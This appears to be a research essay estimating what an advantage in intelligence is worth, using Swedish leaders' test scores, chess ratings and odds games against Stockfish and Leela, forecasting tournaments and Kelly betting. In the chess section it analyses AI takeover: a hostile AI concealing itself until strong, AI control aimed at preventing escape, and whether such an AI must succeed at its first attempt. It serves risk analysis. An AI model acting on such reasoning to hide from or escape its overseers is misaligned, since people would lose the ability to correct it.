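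Taken literally, the same model implies that someone about 12 SD above average in ability but ordinary in every other way would have an even chance of reaching a post that one man in 1,000 gets. No one has ever been that able, so this is an extrapolation. The Swedish data can separate the top 1 per cent from the next 1 per cent, but they include too few people beyond about +3 SD to show whether the line stays straight even there.

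Extra intelligence could become either less or more useful as the advantage grows. If Barak and Edelman are right about chaos, even an enormous advantage in planning would soon stop helping, because nobody can predict the relevant events. They also doubt that extra intelligence helps much with persuasion, and compare it to trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone. On the other hand, some qualities the army psychologists looked for, such as persistence and emotional stability, may be easy to build into a machine. A sufficiently able system might also learn to imitate an outgoing manner, even though a shy person can't easily stop being shy.

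Most importantly, these men got their positions legally, from voters, parties, boards or their own families. Their scores show how much ability helps someone win that kind of approval. Test scores from men who had seized power would be more relevant to a takeover, but the records come from two peaceful democracies and include no such men.

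## Chess: what a skill gap wins and how many pieces it is worth

The army records show how able Swedish leaders were, but not how far ahead of their rivals they were. In chess, both players' strength is on public record before the game begins. The game involves no luck, and each player is trying to stop the other. For centuries, strong players have given weaker ones a head start by removing some of their own pieces, which shows how much material an advantage in skill can replace. Winning at chess gives nobody authority over anyone else, but beating an opponent who has more pieces resembles a struggle for power more than earning a high salary does.

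### Ratings and expected scores

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that the international chess federation, FIDE, has used since the early 1970s. A win scores 1, a draw half a point and a loss 0. If player A has a rating of R_A and player B a rating of R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A player's expected score depends only on the gap between the two players' ratings, so it is a contest success function based on the difference in strength. A player rated 100 points above the opponent can expect 64 per cent of the available score, one rated 200 points above can expect 76 per cent, and one rated 400 points above can expect 91 per cent.

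After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), and FIDE sets K at 10 for players who have reached 2400. If such a player beats someone rated 100 points lower, the expected score is 0.64 and the winner gains 10 × (1 − 0.64) = 3.6 points. Because these changes move ratings towards the point where expected scores match actual ones, a 100-point gap corresponds to a score of 64 per cent more or less by definition. Ratings measure skill by results, so they can't show how much better at thinking a player has to be to win more often. It is still informative that a single number for each player predicts results against many different opponents.

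The formula is less reliable for very large gaps. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, explains that Elo originally used a normal curve, while the formula above uses a logistic one. The official table from FIDE (2023) still fits a normal curve, on which each player's performance varies from game to game with an SD of 200 points. The curves agree at gaps of 100 and 200 points and barely differ at 400, where FIDE's figure is 92 per cent. At 2,450 points, roughly the gap between a casual player and a leading chess program, nobody could play enough games to find out which curve is more accurate. The weaker side can expect about one point in 1.3 million games on the logistic curve and one in 400 quadrillion on the normal curve.

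Players' ratings spread further apart in games that give more scope to skill. Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, rated 320,978 people who had played a version of the dice game Ludo online. The best and worst were 676 points apart, compared with about 2,000 in chess. The Ludo gap is smaller partly because the players had only two and a half months to move away from their common starting rating, and partly because dice give a weak player a chance in every game, which keeps ratings close together however long people play.

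### Close rivals at the top

A chess master has a rating of about 2200, an international master about 2400 and a grandmaster at least 2500. Only a few dozen people are above 2700, and the best player, Magnus Carlsen, has been rated about 2850. The bottom of the range is harder to determine, because FIDE doesn't publish ratings below 1400.

Strong chess players nearly always beat much weaker ones. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, won all 11 of his games in a series of minor tournaments in 2025 against opponents rated 2250 or lower, according to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025). Each win earned him 0.8 rating points because FIDE treated any rating gap above 400 points as 400. FIDE soon changed this rule for top players. In an example from ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, a 2650 player facing a 1900 player now has an expected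 score of 100 per cent in FIDE's table.

But the best players mostly play one another, and their ratings are close. Fewer than 100 points usually separate the second-ranked player from the twentieth, so the average gap between neighbours in the ranking is about 5 points. A 5-point lead gives an expected score of 50.7 per cent. The same thing happens in Lazear and Rosen's tournaments, where entry standards leave competitors too similar for skill alone to decide the result.

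Draws also become more common as the standard of play rises, because a small advantage that would beat an amateur often isn't enough to beat someone who defends well. Suppose two elite players are 20 rating points apart and draw 60 per cent of their games. The stronger player's expected score is 52.9 per cent, or about 23 wins, 60 draws and 17 losses in 100 games.

Draws are less of an obstacle over a long match, because they reduce the role of luck in the total score and make a small advantage more likely to decide the result. With these figures, the stronger player wins a 14-game match about 55 per cent of the time, ties it 16 per cent and loses it 29 per cent. If every game had a winner and the expected score stayed at 52.9 per cent, the stronger player would win the match only about 48 per cent of the time and lose it 31 per cent.

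### Chess skill and general intelligence

Chess ratings measure skill at chess, which is only loosely related to general thinking ability. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with a total of 1,779 participants. Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had a correlation of 0.24 with chess skill and accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in it. Short-term memory and mental speed had similar correlations. The correlation was higher for skill with numbers (0.35) and lower for visual and spatial ability (0.13), which many people associate with chess.

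For full IQ tests, the average correlation was 0.10, and the true figure could be zero. But this average comes from only six results, and it was lowered considerably by one group of elite players, among whom those with higher IQs tended to be weaker at chess. Without that group, the correlation is also 0.24.

The link between fluid reasoning and chess skill was weaker among stronger players, with a correlation of 0.32 for people without an official ranking and 0.14 for ranked players. One explanation is that experienced players rely on patterns they have learned, so reasoning from scratch matters less. Another is range restriction, because the ranked players' ratings were unusually close together, which would lower the correlation. The studies also can't separate the effect of skill from that of age, since all the adults were ranked and most of the children weren't.

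These correlations give a rough idea of what a cognitive edge is worth in chess. The ratings of the ranked players had an average SD of 148 points, so an extra SD of fluid reasoning goes with about 0.14 × 148 = 21 rating points. Between otherwise equal players, that gives the stronger reasoner an expected score of 53 per cent. A correlation of 0.24 and a wider SD of 200 points would raise the advantage to 48 rating points and the expected score to 57 per cent. In both cases, a difference in general ability that would be obvious in a classroom has little effect on the results.

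Chess practice seems to matter more when it starts early. Burgoyne and his co-authors cite a study in which 24 per cent of players who had started by the age of 12 became international masters or grandmasters, compared with 2 per cent of those who started later. Children with a gift for chess may also start younger, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

### An amateur against Stockfish

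Players call a handicap of missing pieces "material odds". At "queen odds", the stronger side starts without a queen. By the traditional count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points of material, not counting the king.

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, uses material odds to test how far better thinking can make up for inferior resources. Titotal, with an estimated rating of about 1100, played the chess program Stockfish 14, estimated at 3549. The Elo formula gives titotal the one chance in 1.3 million mentioned above if both sides start with equal material.

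| Stockfish starts without | titotal's extra material | Result for titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 30% | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 18% | 2 wins in 4 games |
| A rook | 15% | About 1 win in 50 games |
| A knight | 8% | Lost every game |

The samples are small. Two wins in four games are consistent with a true win rate anywhere between about 7 and 93 per cent. But the difference between queen odds and rook odds is much too large to be due to chance.

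titotal's method was to play safely and exchange pieces whenever possible. With an extra queen, titotal began with 39 points against 30. After both sides had lost all their bishops and knights, it was 27 against 18, and the advantage had grown from 30 to 50 per cent. Stockfish also had fewer pieces left with which to set traps. The extra rook was harder to use because rooks start in the corner and usually join the game late. By the time titotal's could do anything, Stockfish had typically won back most of the material.

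The result at two-bishop odds implies that six points of material cancelled out a rating gap of about 2,450, far more than chess players would normally expect. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that a player rated 1400 can give a knight to one rated 1100, which makes a knight worth only about 300 rating points at that level. By that estimate, two bishops should be worth perhaps 700. The most likely reason is that Stockfish plays much worse than its rating when it starts without some of its pieces.

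### Programs built to play with missing pieces

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on the methods of AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind described in 2017. Volunteers have adapted it to play people at material odds on Lichess, and its results are very different from Stockfish's. In 2025 it beat Nakamura 14–2 at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes, despite starting every game without a knight. McShane (2025) points out in *Man and machine* that computers have been so strong for decades that a human who scored two points out of 16 against one with no handicap would have achieved something.

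Kaufman, who helps run the odds programs, describes Nakamura's other attempts in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). At queen odds, Nakamura drew a match of bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz. At rook odds, he lost a blitz match 9.5–4.5, although he had expected the larger handicap to make more difference.

Slow games are a better test of whether the program wins only because people are short of time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a November 2025 event at which players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer. In 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 71 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Allowing for chance, its true score against such a field could be between about 58 and 84 per cent. Many of the opponents were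 teenagers or in their early twenties, and may have been stronger than their ratings suggested.

The people who beat Leela in Jerusalem had to play extremely well. Lichess scores accuracy by comparing each player's moves with Stockfish's preferred ones, and nobody won with less than 97 per cent. Some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. When Leela won, it typically reduced its disadvantage little by little until its opponent made one serious mistake that made the game close, and then won through the opponent's smaller mistakes.

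In blitz games at rook odds, Leela scored 75 per cent against members of the world's top 50 with an average rating of 2714, which is a performance rating of 2909. In the slow games, its performance rating was 2321. More time to think was therefore worth about 600 rating points to its human opponents, which is more than the gap between a master and most of the world's top 50.

Strong players can struggle against an engine in fast games even when it gives them a very large handicap. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat a version of Leela that gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored more than 86 per cent in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move, and Leela's performance dropped by over 100 rating points. In more than 400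 further games, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had a winning score, 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

Public data on Lichess games cover many more players but are harder to interpret. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post, shows how often people at each rating level beat Leela at 14 different handicaps. Its author thinks the figures overstate Leela's strength by a couple of hundred rating points. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. Leela also moves quickly, and its opponents may play faster than they need to in response. A commenter says people probably resign early because the games are unrated and they can always get a rematch. The prize money in Jerusalem gave players a reason not to resign early, so the 31 games played there are better evidence than thousands of casual ones.

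### Expecting perfect replies or likely mistakes

The main difference between the two programs is in what they assume about the opponent. Suppose that a program is a rook down and has two possible moves. A quiet move has an expected score of 15 per cent whatever the opponent does. A trap has an expected score of 80 per cent if the opponent falls into it and 5 per cent otherwise. Stockfish assumes the best reply, so it values the trap at 5 per cent and makes the quiet move. But if a human would fall into the trap seven times in ten, it is really worth

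0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 5 = 57.5 per cent.

In an equal position, a strong program loses very little by assuming its opponent will find the best reply, because sound moves usually win in the end. A program that starts a queen down would lose to perfect play, so it can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. In the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman argues that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one is the one with the better expected result against the actual opponent. The grandmaster Sadler likewise thinks that in odds chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best moves, and is often worth giving up a few more pawns.

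*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) shows that searching longer can make a program worse at odds chess. Leela's ordinary search starts by trying many of the opponent's replies and gradually concentrates on the strongest. After a short search, weaker replies still affect the evaluation, which suits a human opponent. After a long search, the program has found the reply that defeats its own trap, and it evaluates the trap as if the opponent will play that reply.

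Joshi's solution was to stop the simulated opponent from improving during the search. Once the search has tried the opponent's options a set number of times, it fixes the probability of each reply. If seven of the first ten trials went to a tempting mistake, the simulated opponent keeps making that mistake 70 per cent of the time. The search for the program's own best moves continues as before. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent.

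| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The new method was worth about 150 rating points against people online. The volunteers also improved Leela by training a network specifically for games with missing pieces. Earlier versions had learned from normal games, and Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that they played especially badly without a bishop, as if it were still on the board. A commenter on the Lichess data, who wasn't sure of the details, said the new network trained against programs that imitate human players.

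Leela's success doesn't depend entirely on human weaknesses. Kaufman points out that a side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being outnumbered 9 to 8 is better than being outnumbered 5 to 4. Avoiding exchanges is the reverse of titotal's strategy. Kaufman also found that the odds programs did much better than ordinary ones against programs trained on human games, and he expected a smaller advantage against traditional programs.

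titotal's results therefore show how much material an amateur needs against Stockfish, which is much less than an amateur needs against a program designed for the task. In blitz games at queen odds, breaking even with Leela takes someone close to the strength of an international master. titotal, rated about 1100, won nine games in ten against Stockfish with the same extra queen. Some of that difference comes from the faster games, but the choice of program clearly matters a great deal.

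Estimates of what a superior player can do with few resources can also go out of date quickly. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, another leading program, 5–1 at knight odds. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an early version of Leela 7–3 at the same handicap. Nakamura, a stronger player than either, lost 14–2 just over a year later. Computers were far better than people at ordinary chess throughout this period, but nobody had worked hard on making them good at odds chess.

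### What 100 rating points are worth in pawns

Material odds show how much material a small edge in skill is worth. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of the rating gap that a knight offsets at different levels. Counting a knight as three pawns gives the following conversions between rating points and pawns.

| Weaker player's rating | Rating gap that a knight makes up for | Material worth 100 rating points |
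|---|---|---|
| About 2400 | 1,000 | 0.3 pawns |
| 1800 | 600 | 0.5 pawns |
| 1400 | 400 | 0.75 pawns |
| 1100 | 300 | 1 pawn |
| 900 | 200 | 1.5 pawns |

Among masters, an advantage of 100 rating points is worth about a third of a pawn, or less than 1 per cent of the material each side starts with. White, who moves first, usually scores between 52 and 56 per cent, which is equivalent to an advantage of 14 to 42 points. Playing Black may therefore cancel out a 20-point advantage.

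A given skill gap is worth less material at higher levels because strong players rarely waste an advantage. A master who is a knight ahead will usually keep it and win. Young children lose pieces so often that an extra knight hardly matters, and Kaufman estimates that it is worth only about 50 rating points to an average eight-year-old. So a small edge in skill is easiest to offset with resources when the weaker side is already competent.

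More recent estimates of a pawn's value are lower. After the Jerusalem event, the team behind Leela estimated that a slow game would be fair against an opponent rated about 2600 at knight odds and about 2400 at rook odds. It valued these handicaps at about 3 and 4 pawns, so the extra pawn was worth about 200 rating points. Nakamura's two blitz matches give a similar figure. Going from knight odds to rook odds reduced Leela's performance against him by about 210 points, although the program had faster hardware in the second match and Nakamura played White in most of the games. Across the range of handicaps on Lichess, up to a missing queen and two rooks, the team estimated that a point of material was worth only about 70 rating points.

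On these figures, 100 rating points are worth between a third of a pawn and nearly one and a half pawns. The rates come from different groups of players, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the first few pawns of an advantage are worth more than later ones. For two closely matched players, the higher values per pawn apply, so very little material is needed to cancel out a small lead in skill.

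### The amateur and the grandmaster

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, has compared humanity's chances in a fight with a superhuman AI to those of an amateur playing a grandmaster. As titotal quotes him, the details hardly matter because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". The analogy is right that an amateur can predict who will win without predicting all of the grandmaster's moves, which would take a grandmaster's skill. If somebody thinks of a plan for beating the grandmaster, it is sensible to conclude that the plan has a flaw.

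On equal terms, the ratings support Miles. A player rated 1100 can expect about three points in 10,000 games against a grandmaster rated 2500. But that is a gap of 1,400 rating points, and the analogy doesn't work for a small lead. A grandmaster rated 2600 can expect 64 points in 100 games against one rated 2500, so the weaker player can hope to win.

titotal's reply is that the argument also leaves out resources. The same reasoning would show that Stockfish must beat an amateur at queen odds, since it is so much cleverer that it would surely find a way, yet it loses nine times in ten. titotal concludes that at some level of material disadvantage, no amount of intelligence is enough. An AI that people discovered early might have very few resources compared with theirs, and people might also defeat it with the help of a less intelligent AI that they could control.

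Leela's results weaken this reply but don't refute it. They show that an amateur can easily overestimate how safe an extra queen is. But Leela still loses to almost anyone if the handicap is large enough, because intelligence is of little use to a player who has hardly any choices left. One commenter on the Lichess data, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life, beat Leela on about the tenth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. Once it had lost a few more pieces, Leela had so few moves that the commenter could check each one for danger.

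### From chess to other conflicts

Chess leaves out many of the ways in which a cleverer side could make up for having fewer resources. Players can see the whole board, they can't invent new pieces, and the opponent's pieces can't change sides. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. Generals have also beaten much larger armies, so a 30 per cent advantage in numbers would be much less safe than an extra queen was against Stockfish.

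Secrecy could also change when the conflict starts. In odds chess, both players know from the first move that they are opponents and that one of them is missing a queen. A commenter on titotal's post objects that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself at its weakest, and that detecting its deception would itself be a contest of intelligence. titotal's argument is strongest if people catch the AI early, and material odds can't show how likely that is.

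However, hidden information doesn't always help the better thinker, because it also makes outcomes harder to predict. The narrow spread of Ludo ratings shows how chance can reduce the advantage of skill. Wars and political struggles involve a good deal of luck, and allies may join either side, so a lead that would win 64 per cent of chess points could win a smaller share there.

Practice is another difference. By December 2025 the Leela odds programs had played more than a million games on Lichess, and their developers could correct whatever went wrong. The Lichess post compares odds chess with AI control, the attempt to get useful work from AI systems that might be hostile while preventing them from escaping. It quotes control researchers who expect such an AI to have few chances to learn from failure, because its situation could become much worse after people caught it once. A system that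 had to succeed at its first attempt would be more like the early versions of Leela, unless it could practise elsewhere, for example against simulated people.

Chess rules also forbid the weaker side's most obvious defence, using a computer. A beginner with an extra queen and an ordinary chess program would almost certainly beat Leela, because the program wouldn't fall for traps that depend on human mistakes. This is similar to Barak and Edelman's picture of human leaders who rely on AI advisers, where the gap between the rival AI systems matters more than the gap between AI and people. If the defenders' system were only 100 points weaker than the attacker's, the exchange rate for strong players suggests that a small advantage in resources would make up the difference.

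## Forecasting: how skill is spread and what better predictions are worth

Generals, investors and politicians have to act on guesses about what will happen next. Forecasting tournaments measure how good such guesses are. All the forecasters answer the same questions about the news, such as whether a president will lose power by June, and the organisers compare the answers with what happened. Luck and missing information affect the results, as they do in real conflicts, but each forecaster still gets a precise record.

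The usual measure is the Brier score. It adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, counting what happened as 1 and what didn't happen as 0. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, give the example of someone who puts 75 per cent on one of two outcomes, which leaves 25 per cent for the other. If the likelier outcome occurs, the score is

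(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

Brier scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst possible. A forecast of 75 per cent scores 0.125 if the event happens and 1.125 if it doesn't. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes the chance is 75 per cent expects to average 0.375 by saying so and 0.5 by claiming to be certain.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they call 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time. On questions with two outcomes, a well-calibrated forecaster who always gives the more likely outcome a probability of *p* has an average Brier score of 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.32 at 80 per cent and 0.13 at 93 per cent.

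### Superforecasters

The best evidence on human forecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year the project picked its most accurate 2 per cent, called them superforecasters and grouped them in teams for the next year (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

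In the second year, random guessing would have scored 0.53, because some questions had more than two possible answers. A score of 0.32 was roughly in the middle of the field. The best superforecaster scored 0.14, about what a well-calibrated person would get by putting 92 per cent on the more likely outcome on every question.

Teams of superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, by 15 to 30 per cent. The project as a whole beat a similar market of professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25 or 30 per cent. These percentages are reductions in Brier score, and the underlying differences in probability are smaller. For example, a well-calibrated forecaster can cut a score by 30 per cent, from 0.20 to 0.14, by moving from 89 to 92 per cent confidence. Predicting better gave the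 volunteers no say in the American government's decisions.

About 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that for two years in a row the group didn't slip back towards the average, even though a group chosen partly for its luck normally would.

Skill alone probably doesn't explain this. Across all the forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next. If accuracy follows a normal curve, a correlation of that size would keep only about a quarter of the top 2 per cent in the top 2 per cent the following year. The most likely reason for the difference is that the project put the superforecasters in elite teams, an advantage their rivals lacked. Teams were on average 23 per cent more accurate than individuals, and the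 superforecasters had the best team-mates.

### How much of the skill is intelligence

Superforecasters scored higher than other volunteers on several measures of fluid intelligence, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. But the gap was small. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that ordinary forecasters in the project scored higher than about 70 per cent of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, and superforecasters higher than about 80 per cent. If scores are normally distributed, the difference is about 0.3 SD, or 5 IQ points.

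The selection intensity for a top 2 per cent is 2.42, so by the selection formula this gap implies a correlation of only about 0.13 between test scores and accuracy. The correlation would be about 0.2 if the volunteers' abilities varied two thirds as much as the general population's. This narrower spread is plausible because, according to Mellers and colleagues, entrants needed a degree and had to take about two hours of tests. A tournament open to everyone would presumably give a higher correlation.

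Mellers and her co-authors found that political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, time spent thinking and frequent updating also predicted accuracy. A model combining such factors had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, which leaves about 59 per cent of the variation unexplained. Tetlock has said that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does, but Kokotajlo couldn't find any data to support this.

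Rivals can also learn part of the skill quickly, so an edge in forecasting is a poor basis for lasting dominance. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training module that took less than an hour and covered topics such as how often similar events had happened before. The training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four years.

### AI systems reach the top of the range

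The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots. It hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of

probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave to it.

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the average score in each round so far. The last column converts that average into a typical ratio of probabilities, as if every question had been yes-or-no.

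| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals' lead over the bots nearly vanished within a year, falling to 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. The professionals still did better as individuals, though their advantage was shrinking. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring 2026, but only four did in summer.

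In September 2026 an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Another AI system came second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). A single win can be lucky, but a month earlier AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting AI, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

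ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, shows a similar change. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores from October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. (ForecastBench counts only one of the two squared gaps, so its scores are half the size of the Good Judgment Project's.) For well-calibrated forecasters, those scores correspond to putting 91 and 89 per cent on the more likely outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026.

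This comparison is weaker than the one at Metaculus. The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems may simply be copying the market prices they are given. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. The Metaculus rounds don't depend on old human forecasts, and they point to the same conclusion as the institute's comparison.

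Planning also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026 experts still thought AI systems were worse at them than top superforecasters, though nobody had a recent measurement. So an AI system that predicts elections as well as top superforecasters may not be as good as they are at deciding how to win one.

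### Whether skill stops helping at long horizons

Barak and Edelman doubt that a better mind helps much with long-range planning, which they compare to weather forecasting. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks with each additional day until it does no better than the seasonal average.

The mathematics of chaotic systems gives this argument some support. In such a system, a small error ε in what a forecaster knows about the present grows to ε × e^(λ*t*) after time *t*, where λ is the rate of growth. If a forecast is useful until the error reaches a size Δ, it remains useful for

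T = ln(Δ / ε) / λ.

If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by two days, and extending it by 20 days requires an initial error about 1,000 times smaller. Returns to precision diminish steeply but never reach zero. Weather forecasts have improved a great deal with better technology, so the limit at any given time isn't necessarily permanent.

Barak and Edelman predict that the gap between good and ordinary forecasters narrows with distance, and tournament data test this only in part. Kokotajlo quotes a finding from the Good Judgment Project that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Skill therefore gave at least 200 days of extra warning and was still useful most of a year in advance, but the comparison can't show whether the gap narrowed. The questions also ran for only a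 few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), while the plans Barak and Edelman have in mind could take a decade.

Tetlock's earlier study, from 1987 to 2003, asked experts about events up to five years ahead. Many did worse than random guessing, and all did worse than simple extrapolation of past trends. Formal statistical models also did significantly better than every expert, so the events can't have been entirely unpredictable. Expertise may add nothing to a rule of thumb over long periods, or the experts may have failed because they were overconfident. According to Kokotajlo, geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or 20 years.

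Even good forecasters do badly on some subjects at short range. Alexander says that both people and AI systems have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it went on to solve one. Chance could explain that miss, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain that way. Anyone whose long-term plan depends on what rival AI systems will be able to do faces the same difficulty.

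The main reply to Barak and Edelman is that a cleverer rival may not need to see far ahead. Someone who predicts the next month slightly better than others can act on the forecast, reassess and repeat. Over ten years, small gains in many of the 120 months could add up to a large lead without a long-term plan. The chess program Leela often wins from a rook down similarly, by gradually reducing its disadvantage.

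Barak and Edelman answer that people will have AI advisers for short-range work too. Small advantages would then accumulate only for the side with better short-range predictions, which needn't be the side run by an AI. For small advantages to accumulate, the gains also have to carry over from one round to the next. A gambler who wins has more money to stake on the next bet, but a chess player starts every game with the usual 16 pieces.

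### The value of an edge in repeated bets

Betting shows how fast a small edge can grow when gains do carry over. Suppose that a gambler can bet any amount at even money, so that a winning bet of €10 brings a profit of €10, and wins with probability *p*. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For even-money bets it is a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the gambler's current wealth, or 4 per cent for someone who wins 52 per cent of the time. The logarithm of wealth then grows on average by

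g = *p* × ln(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(2 − 2*p*)

per bet, and wealth typically doubles after ln 2 / g bets.

| Chance of winning | Share of wealth staked | Typical growth per bet | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.02% | About 3,470 |
| 52% | 4% | 0.08% | About 870 |
| 54% | 8% | 0.32% | About 216 |
| 58% | 16% | 1.29% | About 54 |

Each time a gambler's edge over 50 per cent doubles, their money grows about four times as fast, because they can safely stake twice as much and also gain twice as much on each euro staked. Each extra point of accuracy therefore adds more to growth than the one before. A gambler who wins 52 per cent of bets needs about 870 bets to double their money. Over the same number of bets, a gambler who wins 54 per cent typically multiplies theirs by 16, and so ends up eight times as rich as the first if both started with the same amount.

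Even this favourable game is slow and risky for someone with a small edge. After 870 bets, the 52 per cent gambler still has more than a one in four chance of being poorer than at the start. If the gambler tries to win faster by staking more than about 8 per cent of their wealth on each bet, their wealth tends to shrink, even though every bet is in their favour.

If one team offered odds based on its own probabilities and the other bet against it optimally, the bettor's wealth would grow on yes-or-no questions at a rate per question equal to its lead in Metaculus points divided by 100. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead of 20 points would have doubled their money every three or four questions. With a lead of 0.26 points, doubling their money would take about 270 questions, assuming that the lead was not luck.

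### What stops the growth in markets

Even a forecaster with an edge can win only as much as other people are willing to bet. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder at a conference who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That is nearly 16 doublings, or roughly what 3,400 even-money bets would produce at a 54 per cent win rate. This is the founder's own account, and people whose AI lost money have less reason to share their results. If it is true, another seven months of the same growth would turn $2 million into about $114 billion, but Alexander describes prediction markets as only a multi-billion-dollar industry, so the founder would run out of people to bet against long before then.

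Large bets also move the price. Suppose that a contract pays €1 if an event happens and costs 50 cents, and that every 1,000 contracts a trader buys raise the price by one cent. A trader who knows that the true chance is 54 per cent should stop after 4,000 contracts, when the price reaches 54 cents. The average price paid is then 52 cents, so the expected profit is 4,000 × €0.02 = €80. If the true chance is 52 per cent, the highest possible expected profit is €20. Doubling the edge still quadruples the profit, but a billionaire can't expect to make more from this contract than someone with a few thousand euros. Once a trader has enough money to reach that limit, each similar question adds the same expected amount, so wealth no longer compounds.

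Fees can wipe out a small edge. Many bookmakers pay a profit of €10 on a winning €11 bet, so a gambler has to win 52.4 per cent of the time to break even. A gambler who wins 52 per cent of the time loses money on average. One who wins 54 per cent of the time can still make a profit, but needs about 1,300 bets to double their money, compared with 216 at fair odds. In a market with fees, a small improvement can therefore be worth a great deal to a trader close to the break-even point and nothing to one far below it.

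Competitors also learn from one another. When a well-informed trader buys, the price moves towards that trader's forecast, and everyone else can see the new price. This makes market prices hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026, including the superforecasters' combined forecast. None had demonstrably beaten the market prices they saw before forecasting. Forecasting methods spread too. Alexander estimates that general-purpose AI models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a company that relies on such a system has to keep improving it to stay ahead.

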